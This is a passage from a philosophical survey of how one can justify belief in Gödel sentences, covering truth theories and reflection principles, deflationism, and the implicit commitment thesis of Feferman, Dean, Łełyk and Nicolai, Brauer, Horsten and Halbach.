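Tennant (2002) summarised Dummett as arguing that every instance of G is true because T proves every instance and proof in T guarantees truth. Franzén (2003), in *consistency and completeness in natural language*, objected that this reverses the order of the reasoning. If T is consistent, it does not prove G. So no number codes a proof of G, which means that every instance is true. We know that T proves the instances because we already know that they are true and that T proves every true sentence of this simple kind.

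Tennant answered with a way to show that T proves the instances without first calling them true. If T proved Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) for some n, there would be a proof of G in T. Assuming that T is consistent, there is no such proof, so T does not prove Prf(n, ⌜G⌝). Since T decides every sentence of this form, it proves the negation, which is A(n). Franzén replied that he would be baffled if anyone went on to infer from this that A(n) is true. The argument already uses the fact that no number codes a proof of G, and the truth of the instances consists in that fact. Tennant then wrote out the whole argument to show where the notion of truth enters. He saw no vicious circle in it, though it begins by assuming that T is consistent.

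The two men disagreed partly about how to read Dummett, a question that Tennant said did not much concern him. Their justifications of G agree on the most important point, which is that the instances follow from the unprovability of G, and the unprovability of G follows from the consistency of T. If T were inconsistent, it would prove G, some number would code the proof, and the instance for that number would be false. A clear conception of the numbers lets a person infer G from its instances, but does not establish the instances themselves.

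Wright quotes Dummett as writing that the argument "proceeds under the hypothesis" that the system is consistent. Dummett thought we could always discharge this hypothesis for a system we find intuitively correct. He reasoned that its axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so all its theorems are true. Since no true sentence has a true negation, the system is consistent. Dummett's argument therefore takes its main premise from Tarski's.

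### Tarski's argument from the truth of the theorems

Tarski remarked in a postscript to his work on truth that a stronger theory with a correct definition of truth can settle the sentences Gödel constructed. Stewart Shapiro revived the argument in 1998 and Jeffrey Ketland in 1999. For PA, it runs:

1. All the axioms of PA are true.
2. The rules of inference preserve truth.
3. Hence every theorem of PA is true.
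4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true.
5. Hence 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and PA is consistent.

G follows, because PA proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent.

Arithmetic has no formula that defines arithmetical truth, so a formal version must add a new predicate, Tr, and axioms for it. Sandu lists five:

- Only sentences are true.
- An equation between two terms without variables is true if and only if the terms denote the same number.
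- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∨ B is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
- ∃x A(x) is true if and only if A(t) is true for some term t without variables.

These axioms are compositional, meaning they determine the truth of a complex sentence from the truth of simpler ones. For each arithmetical sentence A, they yield Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

The induction schema of PA has one axiom for each formula of the language, and the language has now grown. Let PA(Tr) be PA with the truth axioms and with induction for all formulas, including those that contain Tr. Let PA(Tr)⁻ be the same theory with induction only for formulas of arithmetic. PA(Tr) proves

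∀x[Prov(x) → Tr(x)],

that is, every theorem of PA is true. Since Tr(⌜A⌝) is equivalent to A, this gives every instance of local reflection for PA, and the instance for 0 = 1 yields Con(PA).

### Where induction does the work

The derivation of "every theorem of PA is true" uses induction over formulas containing Tr in two places.

One claim is that all the axioms are true. Even PA(Tr)⁻ can prove this of any single axiom, because it proves both the axiom and that the axiom is equivalent to its own truth. But PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and a proof has to cover them all together. For an arbitrary formula A(x), the proof assumes that A(0) is true and that A(n + 1) is true whenever A(n) is. To conclude that A(n) is true for every n, it must apply induction to the property "A(n) is true", which contains Tr.

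The step from the axioms to the theorems also uses induction on a property that contains Tr, namely "every line of every proof with at most n lines is true". This property holds for n = 0, and since the rules preserve truth, it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

The argument fails without this extra induction. A theory is conservative over PA if every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan showed in 1981 that PA(Tr)⁻ is conservative over PA. So if PA is consistent, PA(Tr)⁻ proves neither Con(PA) nor G, and it doesn't prove that all theorems of PA are true.

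Cieśliński's *Truth, Conservativeness, and Provability* shows that a small addition is enough to change this. PA(Tr)⁻ proves that all theorems of PA are true once it is given the statement that logic is true, meaning that every arithmetical sentence provable from no premises is true. The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose PA proves B using induction axioms for formulas β₀, …, βₛ and a few other axioms whose truth is easy to check. Logic alone derives B from these axioms, so if their conjunction is true, B is true. Suppose instead that the conjunction of the induction axioms is false. Then, by logic, it is true that there is a number x such that some formula on the list holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, but fails for x. By the truth axiom for ∃, this must be true for some particular number a. But logic alone refutes it for every a, because starting from βᵣ(0) and applying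 "if βᵣ(y), then βᵣ(y + 1)" a times gives βᵣ(a). Since logic is true, this is a contradiction.

The induction in this proof concerns only what logic proves, so it never applies to a formula containing Tr. The resulting theory has exactly the strength of PA(Tr)⁻ with induction for Tr restricted to formulas whose quantifiers range only over numbers below some bound.

### Whether the argument needs a substantial notion of truth

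Shapiro and Ketland used these results to argue against deflationism, the view that truth is not a substantial property with a nature to investigate. For deflationists, to call "snow is white" true is to say no more than that snow is white, and the word "true" is useful mainly because it lets us generalise, as in "everything she said is true". Shapiro and Ketland argued that if truth adds no content of its own, a theory of truth should be conservative over the theory to which we add it. But a truth theory that is conservative over PA cannot show that PA is sound, and anyone who accepts PA and understands truth should accept that PA is sound. They concluded that deflationists cannot explain how we recognise that G is true.

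Hartry Field replied in 1999 that the additional strength has nothing to do with truth. *Does Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem Prove That Truth Transcends Proof?* (Vidal-Rosset, 2006) quotes him as saying that "we are committed in advance to extending our schemas to all new predicates". On Field's account, a person who understands the natural numbers already accepts induction for any meaningful property, and "true" is just one example. The set theorist Peter Koellner later defended the same reading of induction, arguing that our conception of the numbers justifies it for every meaningful extension of the language. Sandu is less sure that the extended theory only spells out what we mean by "number". He thinks it involves reflecting on our methods of proof, which is a different subject.

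Field is right that PA(Tr) differs from its conservative counterpart only in its induction axioms, but induction for a new predicate also adds nothing by itself. If Tr had no axioms other than induction, one could read it as "is equal to itself", and every proof would become a proof in PA. The additional strength comes from the truth axioms and induction together. Cieśliński's theorem makes it even harder to attribute the strength to induction alone, since "logic is true" looks like a principle about truth, not numbers.

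Tennant's reply to Shapiro and Ketland was to do without the truth predicate. He proposed adding to T a form of uniform reflection,

∀x Prov(⌜ψ(ẋ)⌝) → ∀x ψ(x),

for primitive recursive formulas ψ(x), whose instances a program can check by a calculation with a bound known in advance. A(x) is such a formula. The derivation of G then has three steps:

1. T proves A(n) for every number n.
2. By reflection, ∀x A(x).
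3. Hence G.

Tennant's argument for the first step assumes that T is consistent, but Franzén noticed that this assumption is unnecessary. If every instance of G is true, T proves them all. If some instance is false, there is a proof of G in T, so T is inconsistent and proves every instance anyway. The argument then relies entirely on reflection.

That burden is equivalent to the consistency of T. If ψ(x) is 0 = 1 for every x, the reflection principle implies that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. Conversely, if T is consistent and proves every instance of ψ, then no instance is false, because T would refute a false one. Tennant, in *Consistency v. reflection, and the truth of the Godel-sentence*, accepted that, for deciding whether to assert G, asking whether T is consistent is equivalent to asking whether this principle is warranted. He preferred reflection because it preserves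 the structure of Dummett's argument, which passes from the instances to the generalisation.

Franzén also doubted that this inference involves any weighty notion of truth. For sentences as simple as G, arithmetic can define truth, and T itself proves that if every instance is true, the generalisation is true. Tennant thought this would conflict with Gödel's theorem unless one moved to a stronger system. Franzén answered that one need only add definitions. He is right, because T cannot prove that all the instances are true. Tennant needs reflection to get from "T proves every instance" to "every instance is true", which is the step that goes beyond a consistent T.

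Ketland objected that Tennant gave no reason to accept the reflection principle, whereas PA(Tr) proves it. All theorems of PA are true, so if PA proves a sentence, that sentence is true, and the truth axioms then allow one to drop the word "true". Ketland compared Tennant's modesty to that of a scientist who abandons explanation altogether. Sandu agrees to the extent that he sees no justification for the principle except the intuitive understanding of the standard model that Dummett appealed to.

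Franzén raised a related difficulty for Tennant's view that a person who accepts reflection is expressing a willingness to assert whatever T proves. Such a person may well accept "if T proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, then there are", because they expect any actual proof to convince them. They cannot accept "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" on that basis, since no proof would convince them that 0 = 1. To accept that conditional, they have to hold that T is consistent. Tennant answered that trust in T already brings such principles with it. This is a separate view about what entitles a person to G.

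Ketland's derivation of the reflection principle from PA(Tr) may explain why the principle holds for PA, but it is not independent evidence that it does. Anyone who doubts the principle has at least as much reason to doubt PA(Tr), because PA(Tr) implies the principle.

When the dispute resumed in 2005, the two sides turned out to be defending different conclusions. Ketland (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, wrote that proving "all theorems of PA are true" requires the truth axioms with full induction, or something at least as strong. Tennant replied that he had only ever tried to justify asserting G. Ketland's conclusion requires less than he claimed, because by Cieśliński's theorem the truth axioms and "logic is true" are enough to prove it. Together they amount to only limited induction for Tr. Tennant's conclusion does not need a truth predicate, but without one a person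 cannot state the soundness of PA in a single sentence and can only accept the conditionals Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, one for each A.

Cieśliński thinks that deflationists should not be content with the list of conditionals. By their own account, the truth predicate is for generalising, so they need a theory that proves basic generalisations such as "logic is true". He suggests they can get one if they trust logic in the enlarged language and so accept a reflection principle: for every number n, if logic proves ψ(n), then ψ(n) holds, even if ψ contains Tr. For every n, logic proves that if φ holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, then φ(n). The reflection principle turns these infinitely many facts into induction for φ. Adding it to PA(Tr)⁻ therefore yields PA(Tr), which proves that PA is sound.

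The conservativeness results therefore do not refute every form of deflationism, but they do show that Con(PA) does not follow from the compositional truth axioms alone. To derive it, everyone in the dispute adds induction for Tr, reflection for PA or reflection for logic.

### What Dummett concluded about the natural numbers

Dummett wanted his argument to protect the thesis that the meaning of an expression lies in its use, not to defend a realm of numbers that exists independently of us. The argument for G seems to threaten this thesis. If a formal system T describes how we establish claims about all natural numbers, yet we can recognise a truth that T leaves open, then what we understand by "natural number" seems to exceed any description of how we use it.

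Dummett's answer was that the concept of a ground for asserting something about all natural numbers is indefinitely extensible. Given any definite description of such grounds, Gödel's construction provides a natural way to extend it. Someone who accepts T comes to accept G, the system formed by adding G to T has its own Gödel sentence, and so on. No single system captures the concept, and he concluded that the meaning of "natural number" is inherently vague. The vagueness affects what counts as a ground for a general claim about numbers, but not the criterion for being a number.

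Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, gives a formal version of Dummett's idea that uses no model of the numbers. In place of truth, he defines when a set of inferential commitments supports a sentence. A set supports a generalisation if it supports every instance that can be formed with the language's terms. The language of PA has terms only for ordinary numbers, so the definition builds in Dummett's step from the instances to the generalisation. Gheorghiu proves that PA supports Con(PA) even though it does not derive it. This gap between support and derivation disappears if the language has an unlimited supply of additional names. The result gives no assurance that PA is consistent, because in this semantics an inconsistent theory supports every sentence, including its own consistency statement.

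### Wright's criticism

Wright asks whether Dummett's argument demonstrates G. He calls a proof suasive if someone undecided about the conclusion could reasonably trust its methods and would then be rationally obliged to accept the conclusion. The argument from true axioms fails this test, since hardly anyone who grants that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth is still undecided about consistency. Wright's example is naive set theory, which assumes that every condition determines a set. Before anyone found the contradiction in that assumption, adherents of the theory could have "demonstrated" its consistency in the same way.

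According to Wright, if we drop the requirement and count arguments that are not suasive as demonstrations, the argument no longer establishes that we can recognise truths beyond every formal system, which is the premise that created Dummett's problem about meaning. John Lucas and Roger Penrose need the same premise for their claim that no machine can match the human mathematician. Wright suspects that people who claim to see that G is true confuse "the discovery of a commitment with the discovery of a truth". Gödel's proof shows them that they are committed to G if they regard their arithmetic as consistent, but it does not show that their arithmetic is consistent.

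Wright considers a defence he calls the Simple Argument. A proof of P in T justifies P only if T is sound, and mathematicians routinely leave this condition unstated. Gödel's reasoning establishes that if T is sound, then G. So G seems to be in the same position as any theorem whose proof uses all the resources of T. Wright objects first that if we must attach every presupposition of a proof to its conclusion as a condition, there is no end to them, because the proof of the conditional has presuppositions too. Second, when T is sound, working through a proof of P in T verifies P, but proving only "if T is sound, then G" does not verify G. He does not regard either objection as decisive.

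Wright also sketches a way for intuitionists to prove each instance ¬Prf(k, ⌜G⌝) without assuming that T is consistent. Intuitionists take a proof of ¬B to be a method for turning any proof of B into a proof of a contradiction. Suppose a calculation verified that k codes a proof of G. Then T would prove Prf(k, ⌜G⌝). It would also prove G, and therefore ¬Prf(k, ⌜G⌝). Intuitionists who accept all the methods of T would then have a proof of a contradiction, so by their account of negation this reasoning already proves ¬Prf(k, ⌜G⌝). But a constructive proof of such a sentence should guarantee that the calculation would show that k does not code a proof of G. Wright worries that the reasoning would not guarantee this if the intuitionists' methods were inconsistent, so it may depend on consistency after all. He leaves the matter open.

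Wright doubts that Dummett's conclusion would follow even if we could always demonstrate G informally. To know that we can always demonstrate the Gödel sentence of an acceptable system, we need a general description of how such demonstrations go. But then we can describe this type of ground once and for all. We can always extend any list of proofs that a computer could generate, but a concept need not be vague just because no computer could list everything that falls under it.

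### What the truth of the axioms explains

Wright's complaint is about persuasion, but Shapiro used Tarski's argument to explain. He imagined a student who already believes, on a teacher's word, that Con(PA) is true, and who wants to know why. The natural answer is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. An explanation can start from premises that a doubter would reject, and from this one the student learns that PA has no contradictions because it describes something, which the equivalence between G and Con(PA) doesn't show.

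The explanation does not extend to every true Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, the canonical Gödel sentence of T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA) is true, but Tarski's argument cannot establish this because one of the axioms of T\* is false. Adding the truth axioms with full induction to T\* even produces a contradiction, because PA(Tr) proves Con(PA). A canonical Gödel sentence is true because its theory is consistent, and having true axioms is one way for a theory to be consistent.

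For PA, the view assumes that every axiom is true, including induction for formulas far more complicated than any that mathematicians use. The formal version of Tarski's argument also assumes that induction remains correct for formulas containing "true". Someone confident of all this can infer G and explain why it holds, but the argument cannot settle whether PA is consistent for someone who wonders about that, because they have at least as much reason to wonder whether all its axioms are true.

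## The view that trusting a system commits one to its consistency

Someone who accepts T asserts what they prove in it, and would have to rethink their position if T proved 0 = 1. According to the implicit commitment thesis, whoever accepts T is also committed to some statements that T cannot prove. Defenders of the thesis usually have in mind either Con(T), from which G follows, or a reflection principle for T. They hold that it would be irrational to accept T and refuse to accept these statements. The commitment does not depend on showing that the axioms are true.

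### From Feferman to Dean

The logician Solomon Feferman studied the effect of repeatedly adding reflection principles to a theory. *On Reflection* (Horsten 2021) quotes his 1962 explanation that these principles, unlike arbitrary new axioms, "express a certain trust in the system of axioms" that came before. In 1988 Feferman described reflection as finding out "what one ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds", when one accepts a basic system. In 1991 he wrote that the acceptability of the stronger systems is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory. On this account, a person who accepts PA needs no new evidence for Con(PA), because whatever supports the axioms also supports their consistency.

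Walter Dean gave the thesis its name and its usual wording in 2015, in a paper that argues against it. In his version, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to various further statements in the theory's language that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Nicolai and Piazza prefer to speak of "additional resources", because reflection principles may clash with some philosophical standpoints. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) quotes Volker Halbach's 2011 remark that accepting a theory without believing in its consistency strikes many logicians as "odd if not incoherent". Halbach has since become one of the thesis's sharpest critics.

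### What "accept" and "committed" mean

On Horsten's notion of acceptance, a person who fully accepts PA uses it in research, perhaps even in designing a bridge, and also believes its axioms without reservation. Since PA has infinitely many axioms, this belief is partly a disposition to believe any instance of induction that comes up. Castaldo and Głowacki argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that accepting a theory only as a useful instrument also brings commitments, though weaker ones.

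"Committed" is harder to pin down, and there are at least three readings of it.

- A person who accepts T already believes Con(T), perhaps without ever having put it into words.
- A person who accepts T ought to accept Con(T), and is irrational if they do not.
- A person who accepts T is entitled to accept Con(T), and does nothing wrong by accepting it without a proof.

It is hard to maintain that everyone who trusts PA already believes it is consistent. A mathematician may never have asked whether it is, and most users of PA have never seen Con(PA), which is a sentence about code numbers. Horsten describes such a mathematician as relying on the consistency of PA without believing it. Brauer thinks the mathematician already has the reason for the belief. He compares learning the coding of formulas to learning French. Someone who sees a black cat has reason to believe *le chat est noir*, though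 they may need French lessons to appreciate this.

Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, distinguish the other two readings, attributing the obligation reading to Dean and the entitlement reading to Horsten. Feferman's "ought to accept" also expresses an obligation. The difference affects what an argument for the thesis must establish. If accepting T only entitles a person to accept Con(T), then someone who accepts T but not Con(T) has made no mistake, so an argument for the entitlement cannot show that refusing Con(T) is irrational.

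### Łełyk and Nicolai's derivation

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai looked for conditions that any account of implicit commitment should meet, and found two that seem modest and together imply uniform reflection. They restate the result in the form below in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023).

Write I(T) for the set of sentences to which a person who accepts T is committed. Both principles refer to a weak theory of arithmetic, S¹₂, which proves that a program always gives an output only when some such program runs in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the length of the input. For theories T and T′ in the language of arithmetic, the principles are:

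- Invariance: Suppose a polynomial-time program converts every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and S¹₂ proves that it does. Then I(T) is included in I(T′).
- Instance rule: If S¹₂ proves that A(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then ∀x A(x) is in I(T).

Łełyk and Nicolai call the second principle Reflection, but it concerns only axioms and does not mention provability. Invariance is the principle that two theories carry the same commitments if their proofs convert efficiently into each other.

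The derivation uses a trivial-looking kind of sentence called small reflection. Fix a formula A(x). For each pair of numbers m and n, the corresponding instance is

Prf(m, ⌜A(n)⌝) → A(n),

which states that if the particular number m codes a proof of A(n), then A(n). The argument then has five steps.

1. T proves every one of these instances. If m does code a proof of A(n), then T proves A(n), and the conditional follows. If m does not, T refutes Prf(m, ⌜A(n)⌝) by a finite calculation, and the conditional follows again. A program can quickly check which case holds and write out the proof, and S¹₂ can verify this.
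2. Let T_A be the theory that has all the axioms of T and, in addition, all the small reflection instances for A. It has the same theorems as T.
3. Each of the new instances is recognisably an axiom of T_A. By the instance rule (with a single number coding the pair m, n), I(T_A) contains ∀x∀y[Prf(x, ⌜A(ẏ)⌝) → A(y)]. This is logically equivalent to ∀y[Prov(⌜A(ẏ)⌝) → A(y)], which is uniform reflection for A.
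4. To turn a proof in T_A into a proof in T, replace each new axiom by its proof from step 1. The conversion is efficient, so by Invariance everything in I(T_A) is also in I(T).
5. The formula A was arbitrary, so I(T) contains every instance of uniform reflection for T.

A shorter argument covers consistency alone. For each number m, T proves ¬Prf(m, ⌜0 = 1⌝), which says that m does not code a proof of 0 = 1. It proves this by calculation if m codes no such proof, and otherwise because T is inconsistent and so proves everything. Adding these sentences as axioms therefore doesn't change what T proves, and by the instance rule, trusting T commits one to their generalisation, Con(T).

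Łełyk and Nicolai also show that their principles require nothing stronger, because both hold if I(T) is just the set of consequences of T together with uniform reflection for T.

### Which principle a doubter would reject

A person who accepts T but withholds judgement on Con(T) must reject one of the two principles, and neither is suspicious on its own. Invariance holds if I(T) is T itself. The instance rule is almost as harmless for a theory like PA, whose axioms come from ordinary schemas. Łełyk and Nicolai prove that if T has such axioms and contains a little more arithmetic than S¹₂, the generalisations the rule yields are conservative over T.

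The conservativeness proof does not cover T_A. An ordinary schema has a placeholder for a formula, but a small reflection instance both uses the formula A and mentions its code. Once the axioms are rewritten as T_A, the instance rule immediately gives uniform reflection for A, and by Invariance the same conclusion holds for T.

Together, the two principles amount to a single rule: if it is elementary to check that T proves every instance A(n), by proofs that a program can quickly write down, then ∀x A(x) is a commitment. The rule follows by adding the instances as axioms, generalising, and returning to T. It is a restricted form of the step from "T proves every instance" to the generalisation, which Tennant took as a premise and Franzén identified as the point where one goes beyond a consistent T. The derivation makes progress, since it starts from cases where the provability of the instances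 is elementary and reaches uniform reflection for every formula. But someone who doubts Tennant's step also has reason to doubt the combined rule.

Such a person would do best to reject Invariance. They may accept the induction axioms because of what they take numbers to be, but they accept a small reflection instance because T proves it. The rewriting turns this derived belief into an axiom, and the instance rule then treats it like the other axioms. Brauer defends the implicit commitment thesis but gives a reason to resist this move. He insists that a person accepts a theory under a particular description of its axioms, and that they may be in a position to assent to one axiomatisation but not to another with the same theorems.

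A defender of Invariance can reply that, because the conversion of proofs is so elementary, the doubter can see in advance that they would accept every new axiom. That is correct, but they would also accept every one if T were inconsistent. If m coded a proof of 0 = 1, T would still prove ¬Prf(m, ⌜0 = 1⌝), since it would prove everything, and the derivation would work unchanged. The derivation can therefore show what a person who trusts T is committed to, but it gives no evidence that the trust is well placed.

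The instance rule also depends on every number having a numeral. In ordinary set theory most sets have no name, so the rule applies to few of them. Łełyk and Nicolai first add names to ZFC for the finite ordinals, which serve as the natural numbers. The rule then yields commitments to the consistency of ZFC, local reflection, and uniform reflection restricted to those ordinals. When they instead add a name for every set, the rule adds no strength. The new names do not occur in the axioms, so if the theory proves A(c) for a new name c, ordinary logic already gives ∀x A(x). The rule is powerful in arithmetic because the numerals name 0, 1, 2, … and the person takes these to be all the numbers. Dummett needed the same assumption to infer G from its instances.

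### Brauer's argument from certainty

The derivation does not explain why a theory's commitments should be binding. Brauer offers a reason that applies to theories of which we are mathematically certain, meaning those we have no mathematical grounds to doubt. A test showing only that a number is very probably prime leaves mathematical grounds for doubting that it is prime, but philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not count as mathematical grounds. Brauer's example of a mathematically certain theory is Q, and he challenges the sceptic to name a mathematical reason for doubting its axioms.

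His claim is that if someone is mathematically certain of T under a fixed description of its axioms and rules, they are in a position to be certain of every instance of local reflection for T. Write □B for "B is mathematically certain" and Ax for the statement that the axioms of T hold. The argument has two premises:

- □[(Ax ∧ Prov(⌜A⌝)) → A]
- If □(B → C) and □B, then □C.

By elementary logic, the premise about axioms gives □[Ax → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → A)]. If □Ax, the other premise then gives □[Prov(⌜A⌝) → A], so local reflection for A is certain. Informally, a ground for doubting that A holds if T proves it would be a ground for doubting some axiom, and there are no such grounds. The commitment is implicit in the structure of the person's reasons, so they don't need to be able to give this argument or have any theory of truth.

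Brauer considers the objection that this is trivial, since we can prove reflection for weak theories in stronger ones. He answers that a proof is only as certain as the theory it is given in. For example, ZFC proves the consistency of Zermelo's older set theory, which lacks the axiom of Replacement. Someone who is certain of Zermelo's axioms but not of Replacement does not become certain from this proof that Zermelo's axioms are consistent.

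The premise about axioms is a stronger assumption than Brauer suggests when he calls it obvious. For Q, Ax is a single sentence, the conjunction of the seven axioms. If A is 0 = 1, the premise is that it is certain that Con(Q) holds if the axioms of Q do. Q cannot prove this conditional, because it would then prove its own consistency. PA can prove it, and so can anyone who accepts the principle "logic is true" from the discussion of Tarski's argument. PA has infinitely many axioms, so stating Ax for PA requires something like a truth predicate, which Brauer hoped to avoid. A person who is sure of each axiom but unsure of consistency would be unsure of this premise too.

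Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories we are far from certain of. If justification also passed from axioms to whatever they prove, nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because nobody is ever justified in believing 0 = 1. Ordinary justification does not seem that demanding, since people who believed naive set theory before anyone found a contradiction in it may have had good reasons.

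### Entitlement without justification

For less certain theories, one could argue that mathematicians have to presuppose consistency because an inconsistent theory would make all their reasoning worthless. Brauer objects that a theory whose only contradictions have unfeasibly long proofs might still work well in practice. He also objects that if someone's projects presuppose a theory's consistency, that gives them a practical reason to act as if the theory were consistent, but no evidence that it is.

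Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh (2017) proposed that a person who is justified in believing a theory is entitled to a reflection principle for it without further justification. This notion of entitlement comes from Wright's later work on "cognitive projects", which consist of questions and procedures for answering them. According to Wright, we may rely on a presupposition of such a project if we have no sufficient reason to think it untrue and any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure. His usual example is the existence of an external world.

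Horsten later judged that the joint paper was not convincing because it did not describe the process of reflection in enough detail. He described that process only for the case of consistency. In his account, a mathematician begins in what he calls a "state of innocence", accepting PA without having asked whether it is consistent.

They first notice that they are disposed to believe whatever PA proves. They then realise that if they derived a contradiction in PA, they would lose their commitment to their project. They can either weaken their acceptance of PA, perhaps by resolving to use it until a contradiction turns up, or keep it in full and come to believe that PA is consistent. Horsten argues that it would be irrational to keep full belief in every axiom while treating as possible a situation that would undermine them. If they keep PA and accept elementary reasoning about symbols, they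 can then translate their belief into the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Horsten holds that the person is entitled to this belief without having justified it, and that under favourable conditions it is knowledge. They are entitled to it only if they were already justified in believing the axioms. Someone who believes whatever a guru teaches, merely because they assume he is holy, can reflect in the same way and conclude that the guru is reliable, but they are not entitled to that conclusion.

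On this account, accepting T does not oblige anyone to believe Con(T), because giving up full acceptance is also rational. Horsten knows mathematicians who take this option with ZFC. They keep using the theory, but more guardedly once they see that they rely on its consistency. He also allows a person to decline to reflect at all. He rules out the combination of reflecting, keeping full belief in T, and remaining agnostic about its consistency.

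Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls this a sleight of hand and says he would not accept it in a logic exam in place of an inductive soundness proof. He points out that soundness proofs are not trivial and that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating logical calculi. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". When we accept a familiar theory, we quickly postulate a structure that satisfies it or adopt a theory of truth for it, put together an informal soundness proof, and then forget the additional resources the proof used. With more precarious theories we are less confident, and it is unclear what resources we would need.

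Many people who use both PA and ZFC are more confident that PA is consistent than that ZFC is, which fits this diagnosis. Horsten can reply that they also accept ZFC less fully. But this is presumably because they have a less definite idea of what ZFC describes. If so, their understanding of the subject matter supports the belief in consistency more than the act of trusting does.

Colclough (2023), in *Implicit Commitments of Theories of Arithmetic*, describes positions on which accepting a theory commits one to each of two extensions of it but not to the two combined. He concludes that justification cannot be the warrant behind implicit commitments. He also rejects Wright's kind of entitlement, for a separate reason, and proposes a new kind, "induced" entitlement, instead. If he is right about the structure of commitments, the single set I(T) in Łełyk and Nicolai's derivation is too simple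 to represent them.

### Cieśliński's theory of believability

In 2017, Cezary Cieśliński proposed studying commitment through a formal theory of believability. The theory adds a predicate B to the language, where B(⌜A⌝) means that A is believable for someone who accepts T. Its main assumptions are that every theorem of T is believable, that C is believable if A and A → C are, and that if one can show that every instance A(n) is believable, one may conclude that ∀x A(x) is believable.

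The argument for consistency is the same as before. Elementary arithmetic shows that for every number m, T proves ¬Prf(m, ⌜0 = 1⌝). All these sentences are therefore believable, and so is Con(T), by the rule for generalisations. The theory proves B(⌜Con(T)⌝), not Con(T) itself. The person then treats this as a reason to accept Con(T).

This replaces an assumption about truth with one about reasonable belief, but it keeps the step from instances to the generalisation, so a person who doubts that step can still object to it. They can foresee that T will prove each instance, but an inconsistent T would do so too, for the reason already given.

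Głowacki and Łełyk think the formal results favour believability over its main competitors as an account of implicit commitment. They criticise another use Cieśliński made of it. He wanted to show that truth is "epistemically light", in keeping with deflationism, by using believability to support the generalisations that a weak theory of truth cannot prove. Głowacki and Łełyk argue that the theory of believability is open to a generalised version of the argument from conservativeness and so does not support this view of truth. A philosopher who cares only about getting from T to Con(T) could accept this criticism and keep the theory of believability.

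### Testing the thesis on T\*

Łełyk and Nicolai's derivation applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic, including T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but refutes Con(T\*). For T\*, the derivation even yields Con(PA) directly, because T\* proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Their principles therefore commit anyone who accepts T\* to a contradiction.

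Dean avoids such cases by applying the thesis only to ω-consistent theories. Halbach objects that the person must be able to check any condition on T, since otherwise they could not make their commitment explicit. The restriction may also make the thesis pointless. Since ω-consistency implies consistency, someone who had to establish that T is ω-consistent before relying on the thesis would already have Con(T).

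T\* is not a counterexample to Horsten's or Brauer's version, because it does not meet their conditions. Horsten's thesis is about theories that a person knows, and nobody can know a theory with a false axiom. Halbach cites T\* against Horsten, but the example refutes only Horsten's accompanying remark that a strong enough theory's reflection principles are independent if the theory is consistent. Anyone who accepts T\* also fails Wright's test for entitlement, because they can prove from their own axioms that T\* is inconsistent. If Brauer's argument is correct, nobody could be mathematically certain of T\*, because anyone who was would also be certain of local reflection for T\* and of the theorem that T\* proves 0 = 1, and hence of 0 = 1 itself.

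Halbach allows that a person might accept T\* as a true description of some non-standard structure, but he does not count this as accepting the theory in the relevant sense. In such a structure Prov does not mean actual provability, so Con(T\*) does not express the consistency of T\*, and a person can deny Con(T\*) without refusing to trust their axioms.

For someone who takes T\* to be about the ordinary numbers and ordinary proofs, the commitment does hold in the form that follows from Horsten's account: they must not fully accept T\* without believing it consistent. Adding Con(T\*) yields a contradiction, so they can comply only by giving up full acceptance of T\*. The commitment is therefore a reason to abandon T\* rather than to accept Con(T\*).

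The commitment to Con(PA) has the same form. A person who trusts PA cannot coherently keep their full trust and treat PA's consistency as an open question, but the commitment does not determine which of the two they should change.

T\* is easy to dismiss because it has a false arithmetical axiom. Halbach gives a harder case, the theory IRT, which extends PA with an infinite series of truth predicates T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on. Each predicate applies to sentences that contain only predicates with higher numbers, and each obeys the usual compositional axioms. All the arithmetical theorems of IRT are true, yet IRT is inconsistent with uniform reflection for IRT. Halbach uses this in his "overthinking objection", which says that if the thesis implies that accepting a reasonable theory commits a person to everything, the thesis is wrong. One can reply that IRT is not a reasonable theory, but then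 one has to explain why without appealing to false arithmetical theorems, since it has none.

The objection does not apply to the mere claim that IRT is consistent, Con(IRT). For each n, the part of IRT that has axioms only for T₀ to Tₙ has a model whose numbers are the standard ones, and Con(IRT) holds in that model because it is true. Any contradiction derived from IRT and Con(IRT) would use only finitely many axioms, all of which hold in one of these models, so the two are consistent together. Someone who trusts IRT can therefore accept its canonical Gödel sentence, but cannot accept uniform reflection without giving up part of the theory.

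## The view that one may accept the axioms and withhold the Gödel sentence

Someone can accept every theorem of T, including the conditional "if T is consistent, then G", and still not accept G. To accept G on the basis of that conditional, they need a reason to believe Con(T), and their reason for accepting the axioms may not be one. Suppose they accept induction because of what they take numbers to be. This reason also supports everything that follows from the axioms, since a proof adds no assumptions. But Con(T) does not follow from the axioms, so it needs support of its own. Without that support, they can have no opinion about Con(T), just as they may have none about Goldbach's conjecture. They do not have to deny Con(T) or think it unlikely.

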